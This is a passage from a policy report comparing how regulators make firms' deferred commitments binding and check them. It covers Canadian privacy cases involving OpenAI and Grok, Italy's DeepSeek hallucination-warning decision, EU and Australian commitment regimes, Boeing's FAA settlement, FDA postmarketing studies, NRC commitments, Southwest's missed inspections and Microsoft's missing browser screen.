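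The two closed files also differ in the evidence behind them. Desjardins, a financial group, had suffered a breach affecting 9.7 million accounts, and the federal and Quebec regulators recommended better security and a schedule for destroying old data. The office closed the file after an independent auditor reported that the company's controls met international standards. MGM Resorts, the American hotel and casino operator, had not met its duty to report a breach affecting nearly two million Canadians, and promised to change its procedures. The office was satisfied that it had done so, but the published explanation consists mainly of what MGM said it would do after another breach, which is hard to test until one happens.

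Other companies have also paid outsiders to confirm their corrections. An employee of Global RESP Corporation, which sells education savings plans, improperly collected hospital patients' information. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario reports in *OPC satisfied with actions taken by RESP company* that a third-party audit found the company had put appropriate accountability measures in place. OpenAI promised "corroborating evidence" with its quarterly reports but did not promise an outside audit.

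### PowerSchool and Grok

The commissioner handled two other technology cases differently. In one, hackers had stolen personal information from PowerSchool, an American maker of school software. The commissioner discontinued his investigation in July 2025, after the company had committed to strengthen its security, including its tools for monitoring and detecting intrusions. He made no finding, so the commitment was not a remedy for a proven violation.

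A notice of discontinuance starts the same one-year period for going to court as a report does, so for PowerSchool that period ended around July 2026. If the company's new safeguards turn out to be poor, the commissioner will probably have to start a new complaint. Meta's letter of November 2026 avoids this problem because the investigation of Meta is only on hold. The commissioner has sent neither a report nor a notice of discontinuance, so the one-year period has not begun.

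The Grok case, in June 2026, was the most confrontational. X Corp., the social media company, and xAI, which develops the chatbot, launched the image generator in July 2025 but did not complete an assessment of its privacy risks until March 2026. According to the law firm MLT Aikins, the investigation found that the assessment "did not accurately reflect" the dangers to security, safety and privacy. The companies refused to suspend the generator but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits until the matter was resolved.

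The commissioner gave Grok the harsher label, even though its owners accepted closer checking than OpenAI did. The label seems to depend on whether he believes the promised measures will fix the problem, and it doesn't reliably indicate how much evidence he will get. One advantage of the open-ended timetable is that X and xAI must keep reporting and paying for audits until the regulator is satisfied, whereas OpenAI's reports stop once it has met its other commitments. But if X and xAI stopped, the commissioner would still have to go to court, and his one-year deadline for doing so based on the existing report falls around June 2027.

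### Stronger powers in the provinces

The privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders. If a company ignores a recommendation, the regulator can make it a legal duty without first persuading a judge that the company broke the law. The company must then obey the order or challenge it.

The three provinces differ more in their financial penalties. Quebec's regulator can impose an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company of OpenAI's size, 2% of turnover could be far more than C$10 million. In British Columbia and Alberta, a company faces a fine only if it is convicted of an offence, and the maximum is C$100,000. That is very little for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, so in those two provinces the power to order a change matters much more than the fine.

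Quebec's regulator made four additional recommendations on ChatGPT and expressly reserved the right to investigate further or issue orders over them, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners. One was that OpenAI should stop training on users' chats by default. OpenAI never promised to do so, but Quebec could still order it to. Quebec has the strongest position of the four regulators because it can act if OpenAI doesn't follow its recommendations, as well as if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

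The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta have a harder choice. They concluded that OpenAI cannot obtain valid consent for the data it scraped, so an order to comply with the law might effectively require it to stop offering models trained on that data. A regulator may well hesitate to issue such an order, though neither office has said that this is why it held back.

A court challenge can also delay a binding order. In October 2026, OpenAI challenged the British Columbia order for documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting before the provincial office could decide whether the company had done anything wrong. If the court takes months to rule, the investigation may have to wait for the documents.

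OpenAI's challenge shows what order-making power changes in practice. In British Columbia, OpenAI had to go to court to resist the regulator. Under PIPEDA, the federal commissioner can also compel a company to produce documents during an investigation, but once he has made his recommendations, he has to sue. The challenge is not evidence that OpenAI would break its privacy commitments, because companies are entitled to ask a court whether an order is lawful, and this one may turn out to be too broad.

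### The 2026 privacy bill

The federal government has proposed to close much of this gap. By the end of June 2026, it had tabled Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA, according to *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), a post on a Canadian privacy lawyer's blog. The bill covers only privacy in the private sector. Bill C-27, an earlier attempt at reform, also included a law on artificial intelligence, which C-36 leaves out.

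The first-reading text of the bill from the Parliament of Canada provides for monetary penalties, interim orders and compliance orders that the regulator could file with a court. An unpaid penalty would become a debt to the Crown. People harmed by a breach of the law could sue for damages. The bill would also change who enforces the law by dividing powers between a Commission and the Commissioner.

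With these powers, a federal regulator could order OpenAI to display its notice by a fixed date and would no longer have to prove the whole case to a judge first. Companies would probably also offer more specific promises if the alternative were an order or a large fine. A company could still delay complying by appealing the order, since the bill allows appeals by right in some cases and with permission in others.

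Bill C-36 was last confirmed at first reading, and PIPEDA applies until a replacement comes into force. Even if Parliament passes the bill before May 2027, its new penalties may not help enforce OpenAI's existing commitments, because new penalties ordinarily apply only to conduct after the law takes effect. The commissioner should therefore plan on having only his present powers, and decide well before May 2027 whether OpenAI's evidence is good enough to let the court deadline pass.

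## What makes a deferred commitment binding in other fields?

A commitment binds a firm when breaking it has legal consequences, whether or not anyone can prove the original offence. The European Commission can make the commitments a firm offers legally binding and fine the firm for breaking them. Australian regulators accept undertakings that a court can enforce. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settled a group of cases against Boeing with a deferred penalty, a sum fixed in advance that Boeing would owe only if it missed its commitments.

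Canada's federal commissioner cannot fine OpenAI if it failed to add the promised notice for signed-out users of ChatGPT. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, similarly promised Italy's consumer authority that it would add a warning beneath the box where users type. The authority could fine DeepSeek up to €10 million just for missing its deadline.

### The EU commitment decision

The European Commission enforces the EU's competition rules, which ban cartels and the abuse of a dominant market position. Normally it must prove an infringement before it can order a firm to stop. Article 9 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) provides a shorter route. The Commission gives the firm a preliminary assessment of its concerns, the firm offers commitments to meet them, and the Commission may make those commitments binding by decision. The decision can run for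 a fixed period, and it ends the case without establishing whether the firm broke the law.

Firms like this route because they avoid both a fine for the suspected infringement and a formal finding that rivals or customers could cite in court. The Commission can obtain changes it might have no power to impose after a full investigation.

The Commission may reopen the case on any of three grounds:

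- the facts behind the decision have changed materially;
- the firm has acted contrary to its commitments;
- the firm supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The last ground is valuable when a regulator has relied on a firm's own description of its technology, as the Canadian regulators largely did for OpenAI's newer models.

Reopening the case would be a weak threat by itself, because the Commission would still have to prove it. Article 23 of the regulation therefore allows the Commission to fine a firm up to 10% of its total turnover in the previous business year if it intentionally or negligently breaks a binding commitment. The same ceiling applies to breaking competition law itself, so a firm does not lower the maximum fine it faces by signing commitments and then neglecting them.

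Under Article 24, the Commission can also impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a firm with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €1 billion and the maximum daily penalty about €1.4 million. The Commission can reduce the accumulated daily penalties once the firm complies.

The Commission has five years to impose either penalty, and for a continuing breach, the five years start only when the breach ends. In Canada, by contrast, the commissioner has one year to go to court, which can run out while the firm is still breaking its promise. The Commission has used its power to fine, notably against Microsoft for breaking a commitment to offer users a choice of web browser. These rules may change, since the Commission planned to propose revising the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be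 published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

### Italy's DeepSeek decision

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. It closed its DeepSeek case under the Italian Consumer Code, not the EU regulation, but the procedure is very similar. AGCM opened the case in April 2025 because it suspected that DeepSeek gave users too little warning about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek told users only that answers were "for reference only", and did so in English even when they wrote in Italian.

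DeepSeek argued that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its users already had enough information. It nevertheless offered four measures:

- a permanent banner in Italian below the chat box, and another on the registration page, telling users always to check answers because they may be inaccurate;
- a further warning on answers about sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
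- a full Italian translation of its terms of use;
- technical work to make its models hallucinate less.

AGCM made these commitments binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. It published the decision in its bulletin on 5 January 2026, as Carlevaro reported for Reuters. DeepSeek had until 16 March, 90 days after acceptance, to carry out the measures. It also had to report to AGCM within 120 days of receiving formal notice of the decision, so its report was due on 15 April at the earliest. The commitments have no end date, so DeepSeek can't take the banner down after reporting that it has put it up. The US Food and Drug Administration worries about this kind of easily reversed correction.

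If DeepSeek does not comply, AGCM must impose a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. For repeated failures, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. It can also reopen the case on much the same three grounds as the EU regulation.

The banner does very well on the five questions in the first section, because anyone can see whether it is there. The promise to reduce hallucinations is much weaker. It has no starting figure, target or test, and DeepSeek wrote in its offer, *PS12942* (2025), that it had already given its model live web search and adjusted its training to penalise hallucinations. The company could perhaps satisfy this commitment by reporting what it did before the case ended. AGCM did not rely on the technical work, because it considered the warnings and translation enough to meet its concern.

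Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek delivered the banner. On 30 April 2026, AGCM announced that permanent disclaimers "have therefore been added" in a press release about DeepSeek and two other AI companies, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). This was about two weeks after DeepSeek's report was probably due. But the release does not explain how AGCM knew, or mention any inspection. AGCM does not appear to have published a later decision on DeepSeek's compliance. It had no obligation to publish one, so the absence of a decision could mean that DeepSeek complied or that nobody looked closely.

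A fine might also be hard to collect. DeepSeek has no premises outside China, and when AGCM first tried to notify the company of the investigation, it got no response and had to publish the notice in its bulletin. DeepSeek later hired Italian lawyers and cooperated, but if a company stopped cooperating, the authority might have to pursue the money abroad.

The closure also did not protect DeepSeek from other regulators. AGCM had asked Italy's communications regulator for an opinion, as the law requires for conduct on the internet. The communications regulator refused, arguing that the matter fell under the EU's Digital Services Act and therefore under its own authority. AGCM disagreed, but the communications regulator reserved the right to act itself.

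On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed similar powers for itself in consumer law. It would be able to investigate large companies whose conduct affects consumers across much of the EU, and accept binding commitments from them. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* (2026). For a large company, that would be far more than Italy's €10 million. The proposal still has to go through the European Parliament and the Council.

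### Australia's enforceable undertakings

In Australia, the regulator accepts the promise but a court enforces it. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) accepts undertakings under section 87B, which Parliament added to the country's main competition and consumer statute in 1992, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)*.

Under its guidelines, the ACCC (2024) cannot require an undertaking, so the firm has to offer one, although ACCC staff may raise the possibility and suggest terms. Only the Commission can accept an undertaking, which takes effect when both sides have signed. The terms must be unambiguous and possible to monitor. The ACCC usually expects the firm to admit that it broke the law or probably did. It refuses undertakings in which the firm denies the conduct, calls it accidental, prepares excuses for missing its obligations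 or tries to stop the ACCC from suing later.

The ACCC publishes every undertaking it accepts, except for confidential details. Its register includes one from EE Group Australia, which made an admission, and one from the software company WiseTech related to a takeover. Firms generally monitor their own compliance, though some undertakings require them to hire an independent reviewer. The ACCC's standard template also requires the firm to produce documents on request at its own expense.

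A firm may change or withdraw its undertaking only with the ACCC's consent. This protection is important for any promise with a distant date, because a firm that could change its own deadline could keep postponing it. The firm must apply in writing and give reasons, for example that a term has proved impractical or that its business has changed. The ACCC publishes variations in the same register, so outsiders can see that a deadline has moved.

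If the ACCC believes a firm has broken a term of its undertaking, it generally raises the matter with the firm first and may then apply to court. The court only needs to be satisfied that the firm broke the undertaking. It can order the firm to comply, to compensate anyone who suffered a loss, and to pay the government up to the amount the firm gained from the breach. It can also make any other order it considers appropriate.

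The money at stake can be small. If the hotel chain from the first section had signed such an undertaking and then kept its old passport scans, the breach might have saved it a few days of staff time. The court order matters more, since disobeying it would be contempt of court, but the statute leaves that order to the judge's discretion.

There is little independent evidence on how well undertakings work. In *Statutory undertakings* (2014), the Australian judge Robertson noted that regulators had brought few cases under section 87B and similar laws. This may be because firms usually keep their undertakings or because regulators rarely discover or pursue breaches, and the number of cases cannot show which. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, the ACCC described undertakings as effective and efficient, but it was evaluating its own enforcement tool. Forsyth and Tepper's favourable account concerns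 environmental harm, where undertakings can fund visible repairs.

The ACCC has also changed when it will accept an undertaking. In 2016 it generally sought one only if it believed a breach had occurred or was likely to have occurred. The Law Council of Australia's *Update to ACCC's guidelines outlining the approach to court enforceable undertakings* (2024) reports that the ACCC's 2024 guidelines clarified that the law does not require such a belief, and took a stronger position on admissions. Dropping the requirement lets the ACCC deal with worrying conduct before it has a strong case. It also makes the stronger position on admissions harder to apply, because a firm has little reason to admit a breach that the regulator may not believe it committed.

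Regulators also use undertakings for safety. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, based its guidelines on the ACCC's. Before accepting an undertaking, it considers whether compliance would protect the public from potentially harmful conduct. Like the ACCC, it can go to the Federal Court over a breach.

### Boeing's deferred penalty

In December 2015 the FAA settled two enforcement cases against Boeing, along with 11 other matters. In one case, Boeing was late producing the information needed to install equipment that makes fuel tanks on its 747s and 757s less flammable. In the other, it had not done enough after discovering that a supplier was sending it incorrectly shaped fasteners. Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, then the second-highest penalty in an FAA settlement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boeing to pay 12M to settle U S jet safety cases* (2015).

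Boeing also accepted up to $24 million in further penalties if it did not carry out its obligations over the next five years. The obligations included better management oversight, more training, and increasingly strict targets for the quality and timeliness of its reports to the FAA. The five years began on 1 January 2016, and Boeing had to send the FAA the results of relevant internal audits each quarter, according to World Airline News' *Boeing’s statement on U.S. Federal Aviation Administration settlement* (2015).

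In February 2021, after the term had ended, the FAA (2021) imposed $5.4 million of the deferred penalty, saying that Boeing had missed some of its improvement targets and that some managers had not given enough priority to complying with FAA rules. Under the agreement, Boeing could not appeal. The $5.4 million was 22.5% of the maximum and brought the total cost of the 2015 settlement to $17.4 million. The $6.6 million reported in some headlines includes $1.21 million for two separate cases involving alleged pressure on Boeing staff who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf.

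The FAA did collect payment, which many regulators fail to do after a company misses a commitment. However, it collected only at the end, so Boeing would not have paid for a target it missed in 2017 until more than three years later, when the manager responsible might have moved to another job.

### Could the amount have changed Boeing's conduct?

The $24 million penalty probably would not make the commitment binding by itself. Boeing had revenue of about $96 billion in 2015, so the full $24 million was about 0.025% of a year's sales, or about two hours of revenue. At that revenue, the EU's maximum daily penalty would be about $13 million, and the total would pass $24 million on the second day.

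A company weighing the cost of compliance would also discount the penalty by the chance of avoiding it. Suppose Boeing thought the FAA was equally likely to collect the full amount or nothing. Avoiding the penalty would then have been worth $12 million to the company, or $2.4 million a year. Any improvement that cost more would have needed another justification.

Boeing said at the time that it had already made or was making many of the improvements, according to AVweb's *Boeing, FAA Reach Settlement*. The penalty could not have caused work Boeing had finished before signing, though it may have helped keep unfinished work on schedule.

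Other violations came to light during the five years. In May 2021 Boeing agreed to pay at least $17 million to settle new cases, including over the installation of equipment with unapproved sensors on 759 aircraft, according to FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021). The case numbers in FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) date from 2019 and 2020, when the earlier agreement was still running. This is evidence that the 2015 penalty did not strongly deter violations, though Boeing's record might have been worse without it.

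The best argument for the penalty is that it could lead to a more serious sanction. Under the sanctions policy in FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022), a company's history of violations might justify suspending its certificate if earlier fines have not deterred it enough. An aircraft maker needs FAA approvals to do business, so a suspension could cost it far more than $24 million. But a suspension would also hurt airlines and suppliers, and Boeing may have doubted that the FAA would go that far.

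Boeing always stood to lose far more from a crash than from the settlement, and two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 cost it billions of dollars. If that prospect did not make every manager careful, a larger fine on the company might not have either. Cutting the bonuses of the managers who missed the targets might have worked better, even if the total penalty had been the same. The FAA nevertheless used deferred penalties again in the May 2021 settlement.

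### What must the regulator prove after a miss?

In all of these designs except the ordinary Canadian route, the regulator has to prove only the broken promise:

| Design | What the regulator must prove | Who decides | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's conditionally resolved finding | The original breach of privacy law | Federal Court | Order to correct practices, and damages |
| EU commitment decision | The broken commitment and, for a fine, intent or negligence | European Commission | Fine of up to 10% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties |
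| Italian consumer commitment | Failure to comply with the decision | AGCM | Fine of up to €10 million, and suspension of business for repeated failures |
| Australian undertaking | Breach of a term | Court | Order to comply, repayment of gains, and compensation |
| Boeing's 2015 settlement | Failure to meet its obligations | FAA, with no appeal | Up to $24 million |

A Canadian compliance agreement would move the federal commissioner from the first row to a position much like the ACCC's.

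When a firm breaks a commitment, the regulator may still be able to pursue the original offence. To punish the conduct that started the case, and not just the broken commitment, the European Commission has to reopen the case and prove the infringement. The ACCC's template similarly preserves the regulator's right to sue over the underlying conduct. A firm that breaks its promise can therefore face two separate cases, and the regulator can bring the easier one first.

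A breach is easy to prove only if the commitment is clear. The FAA penalised Boeing partly because some managers had not "sufficiently" prioritised compliance, and what counts as sufficient is a matter of opinion. Boeing could have spent years arguing about that word in court, but it had given up its right to appeal. The ACCC needs a judge's help to enforce a commitment, which helps to explain why it insists on unambiguous terms. Regulators in that position should make the wording their first priority in negotiations, though some vagueness is acceptable when the regulator has the final decision.

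### Do settlements hide wrongdoing?

Critics object that a settlement lets a firm avoid a public ruling. The Boeing and DeepSeek cases partly support this objection. The 11 additional matters in Boeing's settlement concerned unspecified quality control problems and failures to correct them (Fortune, 2015), so passengers could not learn from the announcement what had gone wrong. AGCM never decided whether DeepSeek's old warning was illegal. In November 2026 it opened a case against another AI service, Use AI, partly over the same risk of hallucinations, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*. A ruling against DeepSeek would have given Use AI and every other chatbot company in Italy a clearer idea of what the law requires.

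A formal finding also matters to people who have suffered a loss. Under the European Commission's new consumer proposal, if the Commission found that a company had broken the law, consumers suing over the same practice would not have to prove the infringement. A commitment without a finding would not give them that advantage.

The main defence of settlements is that they fix problems earlier. EU investigations into anti-competitive agreements and abuse of dominance last five years on average, and the Google Shopping case took more than seven, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). In a fast-moving market, a product may be gone before the ruling, as the two ChatGPT models were in the Canadian investigation. A commitment made in the first year could protect people whom a later ruling would not help, even if it were better reasoned.

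The reply is less convincing for DeepSeek. AGCM took 258 days from opening the case to accepting the commitments. It has 270 days to finish the Use AI case, whether or not that company offers commitments, so a ruling against DeepSeek might have come at about the same time, although the company could then have appealed. Boeing's settlement wasn't especially quick either, since the FAA had announced the two main cases in 2012 and 2013.

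The case for settling is strongest when the harm is continuing and the remedy is clear, as with a missing warning, and weakest when the harm is over and the victims need proof of what happened. The ACCC's practice shows that a regulator can avoid some of the secrecy by publishing the terms and insisting on an admission. But a firm that expects lawsuits from its customers may refuse to admit anything, leaving the regulator to choose between an agreement that discloses less and a longer case.

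## How do regulators check delivery, and how has checking failed?

A penalty for breaking a commitment works only if somebody discovers the breach. In 2011 Microsoft released a Windows update that omitted a screen it had promised to show, and more than a year passed before the European Commission acted. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had dealt with overdue safety inspections, although some of the affected aircraft were still carrying passengers. Both regulators had relied on the companies to report whether they were complying.

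### Five means of verification

The weakest check is the firm's own statement that it has finished. The statement could be a lie, but it could also be an honest mistake, because the person who signs it usually relies on what colleagues say. If nobody at the hotel chain in the first section remembered the backup drives, the chain could wrongly but in good faith send a letter saying it had deleted the old passport scans.

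Documents are better because an investigator can check their details against other records. Anyone who faked a deletion log, for example, would have to make its dates and file counts agree with those records. But a written policy shows only what staff are supposed to do, and the firm often chooses which documents to send. A document can also be wrong, as Canadian investigators found with the risk assessment for Grok's image generator.

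Sampling lets the regulator choose what to look at, but it often misses rare failures. Southwest Airlines' chief executive defended the company by pointing out that it had completed over 99% of the inspections in question. Suppose 1% of a large set of inspections were missing. An inspector who checked 50 records at random would have a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99 to the 50th power). She would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a gap. She could do better by concentrating on records where a gap is more likely or more dangerous, and by not telling the airline in advance which records she would check.

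An independent monitor can look at far more than a visiting inspector. In an earlier competition case, the European Commission made Microsoft appoint and pay for a trustee to help check whether it was giving rivals the technical information they needed. The Commission later fined the company €280.5 million and €899 million for failing to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' Out-Law News. A monitor can still miss problems outside the terms of the appointment, and one who hopes for more work from the firm may be reluctant to criticise it.

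The strongest check is to test the result, for example by opening the website or inspecting the fuselage. This avoids relying on the firm's account, but a product can pass today and fail after the next update. Testing is also difficult when a measure matters only in an emergency. Nuclear regulators can't cause a reactor accident to test a promised safety measure, so they have to rely more on records, inspections and partial tests.

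A stronger check does not always take longer. Anyone can test a notice on a website in a few minutes, while an auditor might need weeks to review the procedures behind it. OpenAI's quarterly reports to the Canadian regulators consist of statements and documents, but the regulators could test several of the company's promises themselves.

### The FDA's register of promised studies

A regulator with hundreds of outstanding promises also needs a system for tracking them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a medicine while it still has questions about the medicine's safety or benefits, and the manufacturer agrees to study those questions afterwards. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers both postmarketing requirements, which are studies the company must conduct by law, and postmarketing commitments, which are studies the company agrees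 to in writing although no law requires them.

The agency gives every study one of seven statuses. These were the totals on 30 September 2024, the latest available:

| Status | Meaning | Requirements | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Not started, and not yet due to start | 616 | 151 |
| Ongoing | Under way and on schedule | 346 | 92 |
| Delayed | Behind the original schedule | 485 | 78 |
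| Terminated | Ended early, with no final report | 4 | 1 |
| Submitted | FDA has the final report | 185 | 64 |
| Fulfilled during the year | FDA has confirmed in writing that the company met its obligation | 156 | 59 |
| Released during the year | FDA has dropped the obligation, for example because the study is no longer feasible | 81 | 12 |

The best feature of this system is that it separates "submitted" from "fulfilled". A company can move its study to "submitted" by sending in a report, but only FDA can declare the obligation fulfilled. Canada's "conditionally resolved" label has no intermediate step for when a firm says it has finished and is waiting for the regulator to check.

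FDA also generally measures delay against the original schedule, even if it has since accepted that the company needs more time. This stops a company from erasing a delay by negotiating a new date. For studies in children, however, FDA measures delay against the new date if it has formally extended the deadline.

The headline figures are less informative. FDA counts 70% of open requirements as on schedule, but more than half of those are studies that nobody has started yet. It also counts every submitted study as on schedule, even if the company delivered its report two years late. FDA warns that comparing percentages from year to year is misleading, because new studies enter the total and finished ones leave it.

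It is more useful to follow the studies that began in a single year. Of the 100 commitments made in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 69 by September 2024, and 10 were delayed. Of the 316 requirements from that year, they had fulfilled 112, and 75 were delayed. The two groups contain different studies, so these figures don't show that companies keep voluntary promises better than they obey the law. About half of all the requirements that are behind schedule are for research in children, which FDA can require and which is often hard to do. Companies may also volunteer mainly for studies that they expect to finish.

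A company that misses the original schedule for a required safety study breaks the law unless it can show good cause, and FDA can take enforcement action. The agency cites no equivalent power over voluntary commitments.

FDA relies on companies for much of its information, and each company must report on its open studies every year. In fiscal 2024, FDA expected 750 of these reports. It received 583 on time and 66 late, and the other 101 did not arrive that year. FDA could count the missing reports because it knew when each was due. A regulator without a list of due dates might not notice that a report was missing.

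In 2007 Congress also told FDA to review its entire backlog of promised studies every year and assign start dates and estimated completion dates, which suggests that some studies had no such dates. The public can follow individual studies in an online database that FDA updates quarterly, but FDA removes each study about a year after closing it. The annual totals come out much more slowly, and the FDA notice announcing the 2024 figures appeared in April 2026.

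### When can a nuclear plant change its promise?

Companies that run American nuclear power plants make written "regulatory commitments" to their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each commitment is a promise to take a specific action that the plant's licence does not require. For example, a company might promise to inspect a certain valve every spring.

The NRC divides a plant's obligations and promises into three levels. Legal requirements are at the top, and the company cannot change them without prior approval. Official documents are in the middle, such as the safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains why it is safe. The company can change some of their contents itself, but NRC rules govern how it does so and what it must report. Regulatory commitments are at the bottom, and only administrative procedures govern them.

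A company can change a commitment that is not in the safety analysis report without informing the NRC. If the change has significant implications for public health and safety, the company may have to tell the agency afterwards. The Australian competition regulator is much stricter, because a firm needs its consent to change an undertaking. The NRC's approach is easier to defend for the many promises that have little effect on safety, because reviewing every change to them would take staff away from more dangerous problems.

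Companies decide which of their promises they can change by following a guideline written by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. NRC staff judged an early version acceptable and put off deciding whether the agency needed a binding rule until they had seen how the guideline worked.

The NRC checks the system through audits. In 1998 it audited eight plants and found no major shortcomings but concluded that companies needed more guidance, according to the trade association NEI. The agency later told its staff to audit each company's programme every three years. According to an NRC audit at Three Mile Island, auditors check whether the company follows the industry guideline and carries out its commitments effectively. A company that quietly dropped a commitment just after an audit might not be audited again for nearly three years.

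The audits also had weaknesses. In September 2011 the NRC's inspector general recommended that the agency's audit instructions include detailed directions on sampling, such as a checklist of sources, according to the NRC's *Status of Recommendations*. Without such directions, two auditors could visit the same plant and examine very different evidence. The NRC revised its instructions a year later, adding guidance on choosing samples and on verifying that companies had done what they promised.

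The same revision introduced reviews for "misapplied commitments", which are promises that should have been legal requirements, for instance because the NRC relied on them when it approved a change to a plant's licence. This is probably the most important check in the system, because if a regulator's decision depends on a promise, the company shouldn't be able to change that promise without asking.

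### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA responded by requiring airlines to check older 737s for cracks. Under the version in force in 2007, an airline had to inspect certain models every 4,500 flights once they had made 35,000. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) sets out what happened when Southwest missed some of these inspections:

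1. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered the problem, which affected 46 aircraft.
2. On 15 March it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline. The FAA requires airlines to ground aircraft in this situation and its inspectors to make sure they do. The inspector didn't tell Southwest to ground them.
3. Instead, he encouraged the airline to report the violation through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty.
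4. On 19 March the FAA accepted the disclosure. Southwest stated that it was complying, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft.
5. Some of the aircraft kept flying. In the eight days after Southwest first told the inspector, they made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them.
6. When the airline finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

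Two FAA inspectors and some Southwest officials said the principal inspector had knowingly let the flights continue. An internal FAA review reached the same conclusion in April 2007. The agency did not start enforcement action against the airline until November, and it proposed a fine only in March 2008, after the two inspectors' complaints had reached Congress.

The FAA's principal inspector had too much control over the case. He could both accept Southwest's disclosure and close it, and his manager did not know how serious the violation was. Southwest's manager for compliance with airworthiness directives was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the principal inspector and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency.

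The FAA also had little independent evidence about Southwest. Its inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for following safety directives since 1999. The disclosure programme required a comprehensive solution before the FAA could waive a penalty, but the agency kept accepting new disclosures as the violations recurred. Southwest violated four directives eight times between December 2006 and the inspector general's report.

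One of the two whistleblowers had been raising concerns since 2003. After he complained about the disclosure, someone filed an anonymous complaint against him, which was never substantiated, and the FAA removed him from his oversight duties for five months. The agency transferred the principal inspector to another office.

Southwest Airlines answered that it had reported the gap voluntarily, worked out a solution with the FAA and reinspected the aircraft within ten days. Much of this is consistent with the inspector general's account. Southwest deserves some credit for reporting the mistake the day after finding it, but its answer doesn't explain why it left uninspected aircraft in service or said that it was complying.

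The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million penalty. In the 2009 settlement, Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million, an amount that would double if it did not make specified safety improvements, according to AviationPros, an aviation trade publication. The FAA counted 59,791 flights by aircraft with overdue inspections, so the initial payment came to about $125 a flight. That count covers the whole violation period of up to nine months, while the inspector general's 1,451 flights took place after the airline had told the FAA.

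FlightGlobal reported that the settlement included 13 extra safety tasks, with staged deadlines over the following year. NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections* reported that FAA inspectors were to monitor the airline's progress. The agency that had just failed to check the original correction was therefore responsible for the follow-up, but the staged deadlines at least gave its inspectors several early opportunities to notice a problem.

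The inspector general also recommended changes inside the FAA. The agency agreed to have a second official review disclosures before accepting and closing them, but it refused to rotate supervisory inspectors periodically. Rotation would have made it harder for an inspector to grow too close to an airline. More than a decade later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) still criticised the agency's supervision of the same airline.

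### Microsoft's missing browser screen

In 2009 the European Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had abused its dominant position by tying its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows. Microsoft offered to show a "choice screen" for five years to European users who had Internet Explorer as their default, from which they could install rival browsers.

The European Commission asked for outside comments on Microsoft's offer and received 19 responses. Some objected that the offer did not provide for monitoring. Opera, the browser company that had brought the complaint, also called for adequate monitoring and reporting. Microsoft then promised to report on its own compliance after six months and once a year after that. The Commission decided that this met the concerns and made the commitments binding in December 2009.

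The screen appeared in March 2010 and worked well at first, with users downloading 84 million browsers through it by November. Microsoft then left it out of Windows 7 Service Pack 1, a large update to the operating system. According to the European Commission, the screen was missing from May 2011 until July 2012, and 15 million Windows users in the EU did not see it.

Microsoft's reports did not reveal the missing screen. In late 2011 the company assured the Commission that it was complying, and rivals eventually reported the problem, according to *Antitrust Alert* by the law firm Jones Day. The Commission opened an investigation in July 2012. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, said then that he had "trusted the company's reports were accurate", quoted in ITPro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case*.

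Microsoft acknowledged that the screen had been missing and blamed a technical error. In March 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million, or about €37 for each user who missed the screen. It was the first fine for breaking this kind of commitment. Hannes Snellman, another law firm, estimated the fine at about 1% of Microsoft's turnover, a tenth of the legal maximum. The Commission had reduced the fine because Microsoft cooperated with the investigation and supplied useful information.

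The fine was large enough to get other companies' attention, but it could not undo the 14 months in which the choice screen was missing. Most users had little chance of noticing, since people who have never seen a choice screen don't know to expect one. Rival browser companies had a financial reason to check whether it appeared.

Almunia later explained that the Commission had left monitoring to Microsoft because the commitment was straightforward, according to Out-Law News' *Regulator will be 'stricter' in monitoring commitments made to resolve competition concerns*. This was a poor reason, because a straightforward commitment is also easy for a regulator to check. A Commission official could have installed the new version of Windows on a test computer, set Internet Explorer as the default browser and checked whether the screen appeared. The official would have had to repeat the test after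 the update, because a test at the screen's launch would have found nothing wrong.

### Relying on the firm to report its own failure

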